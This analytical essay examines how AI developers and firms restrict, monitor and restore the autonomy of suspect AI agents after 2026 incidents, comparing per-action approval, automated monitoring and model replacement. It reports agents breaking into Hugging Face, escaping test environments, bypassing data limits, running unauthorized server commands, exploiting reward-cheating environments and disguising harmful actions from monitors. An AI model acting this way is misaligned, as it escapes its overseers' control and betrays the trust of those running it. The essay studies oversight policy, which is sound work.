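Most of the work that resumed was monitored automatically. OpenAI's new system inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If they report a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company had used lessons from that incident to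 improve its monitoring, so this result may not show how well the system would detect a different kind of attack.

Anthropic also resumed most of its work under automated monitoring. Its new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server and found ways around limits on the data it could reach. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut live web access for internal evaluations. That restricts what an agent can reach, but it doesn't require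 a person to approve the agent's actions inside the test.

Amazon's response to the 13-hour outage of December 2025 was even narrower. The company blamed misconfigured access controls, not its coding agent, so it kept the agent in use and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review works better against a model that oversteps its limits than against one that hides its faults.

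Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave up autonomy for longer. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. In April 2024 it returned to Phoenix roads with people driving, and the next month it let the software drive with a safety driver at the wheel. Cruise had not resumed driverless service by December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

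A car with a safety driver acts unless the driver intervenes, rather than waiting for approval of each turn, so it is closer to level 6 on the 1978 scale than to level 5. Cruise could also keep its cars off the road, whereas an AI developer can't stop customers from building new scaffolds. Still, Cruise's history shows that a company may accept close supervision for months when a regulator controls its permits.

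### How users give up approval

People tend to move away from approving each action. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled, to more than 40%, as users gained experience. The default at the time was to ask before each action, so these users had chosen to change it.

Users also let the agent work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

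Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, so Anthropic does not think they are abandoning oversight. In its view, people can oversee an agent without approving every action, but they need to be able to intervene when it matters. It therefore advises governments against requiring such approval, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

A less favourable reading is that people stop checking because approval is tedious, and then interrupt mainly to get better work out of the agent. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't show how often people stopped a dangerous action. Anthropic, which sells the agent, also benefits when customers let it do more.

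The two readings differ most over irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the roughly one million tool calls in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly, about 27% of jobs with 40 actions would include at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so many jobs would have none and others several. Claude classified the calls, and it couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones.

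A person overseeing a suspect model may be able to intervene but not recognise the harm in time. OpenAI found that a long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together produced an outcome nobody would have approved. Even an action that is easy to undo can be one of those steps.

A developer that wants per-action approval for a suspect model therefore has to remove the option to turn that approval off. Anthropic would also have to move away from automated review, which it made the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. Its staff had already told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone in the company used automated review.

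### What a restricted firm loses to its rivals

A firm that keeps the suspect model as an assistant can still use it to diagnose faults, draft programs and criticise plans. People already make many of the important decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users make about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of decisions about how to do it. If they had to approve each action, they would make many more of the decisions about how. An expert's instruction typically sets off about 12 actions, so an expert who now gives one instruction and waits would have to answer about a dozen requests.

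The firm's output might fall by almost nothing or by more than half, depending on which form of assistant it keeps. How far it would fall behind its rivals depends on what they do with their agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large companies by the IT firm Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 16% had deployed agents across the whole company. Many firms could therefore restrict a suspect model without falling far behind. Software companies have more to lose, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample.

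Monitoring is an attractive alternative to approval because it uses computers instead of people's time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A firm whose developers are already short of time to review work would probably rather use the extra computing than have them answer a dozen approval requests per instruction. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic restored monitored agents instead of keeping approval. But saving developers' time is worthwhile only if the monitor catches the suspect model's harmful actions, including any the model has learned to disguise.

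Competition puts more pressure on developers, because one that withdraws its agent can lose sales to a rival. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after the break-in and the extra safety work that followed delayed Astra's release by some weeks. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

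These pauses show that restraint is possible despite competition. They were mostly short, though, and concerned testing and training, so customers didn't lose a product they were already using. Withdrawing autonomy from a popular commercial agent would cost more. Anthropic argues that the industry needs a lawful way for companies to coordinate and verify slowdowns. Such a mechanism could also cover restrictions on suspect models, and a developer would have less to fear from restricting its own model if rivals had to respond to similar evidence in the same way.

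### Could another model do the agent's work?

A firm may be able to keep its autonomous agents by replacing the suspect model inside them with another. Because the scaffold is separate from the model, this can be as simple as changing a setting and testing the result. The firm then loses only the difference in performance between the two models. If restricting the suspect model would cut output by 14% and replacing it would cut output by 5%, the firm would lose less by replacing it.

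A replacement that deserves more trust is hard to find. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents from July and August 2026 involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In each case, a model went beyond the limits of a test, and several reached other organisations' systems. Some of these tests deliberately ran the models without their usual safeguards, so the incidents don't show that every developer's commercial agent is misaligned. But a model with no known incidents may have had less scrutiny.

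An older or less capable model may be enough for routine work. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering firm QBurst, told Business Standard that most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now. A firm could give routine tasks to an agent running on such a model and consult the suspect model only on hard problems. A person would still have to decide whether to follow the suspect model's advice, because an agent that followed it automatically would restore that model's autonomy.

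### Who decides when to restore it

A firm that loses output every week the restriction lasts may be tempted to read unclear evidence in the model's favour. It can reduce that temptation by deciding in advance what evidence would justify restoring autonomy, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the delayed work. After the break-in, OpenAI began writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

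Anthropic used fixed conditions in an earlier case. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks its models learn from) for about a month because some rewarded cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after their owners had repaired them and they had passed a new review.

Anthropic later found that the conditions hadn't always held. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, and flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have. An operator deciding whether to trust a suspect model again could also wrongly dismiss warnings, particularly if the model has worked well as an assistant in the meantime.
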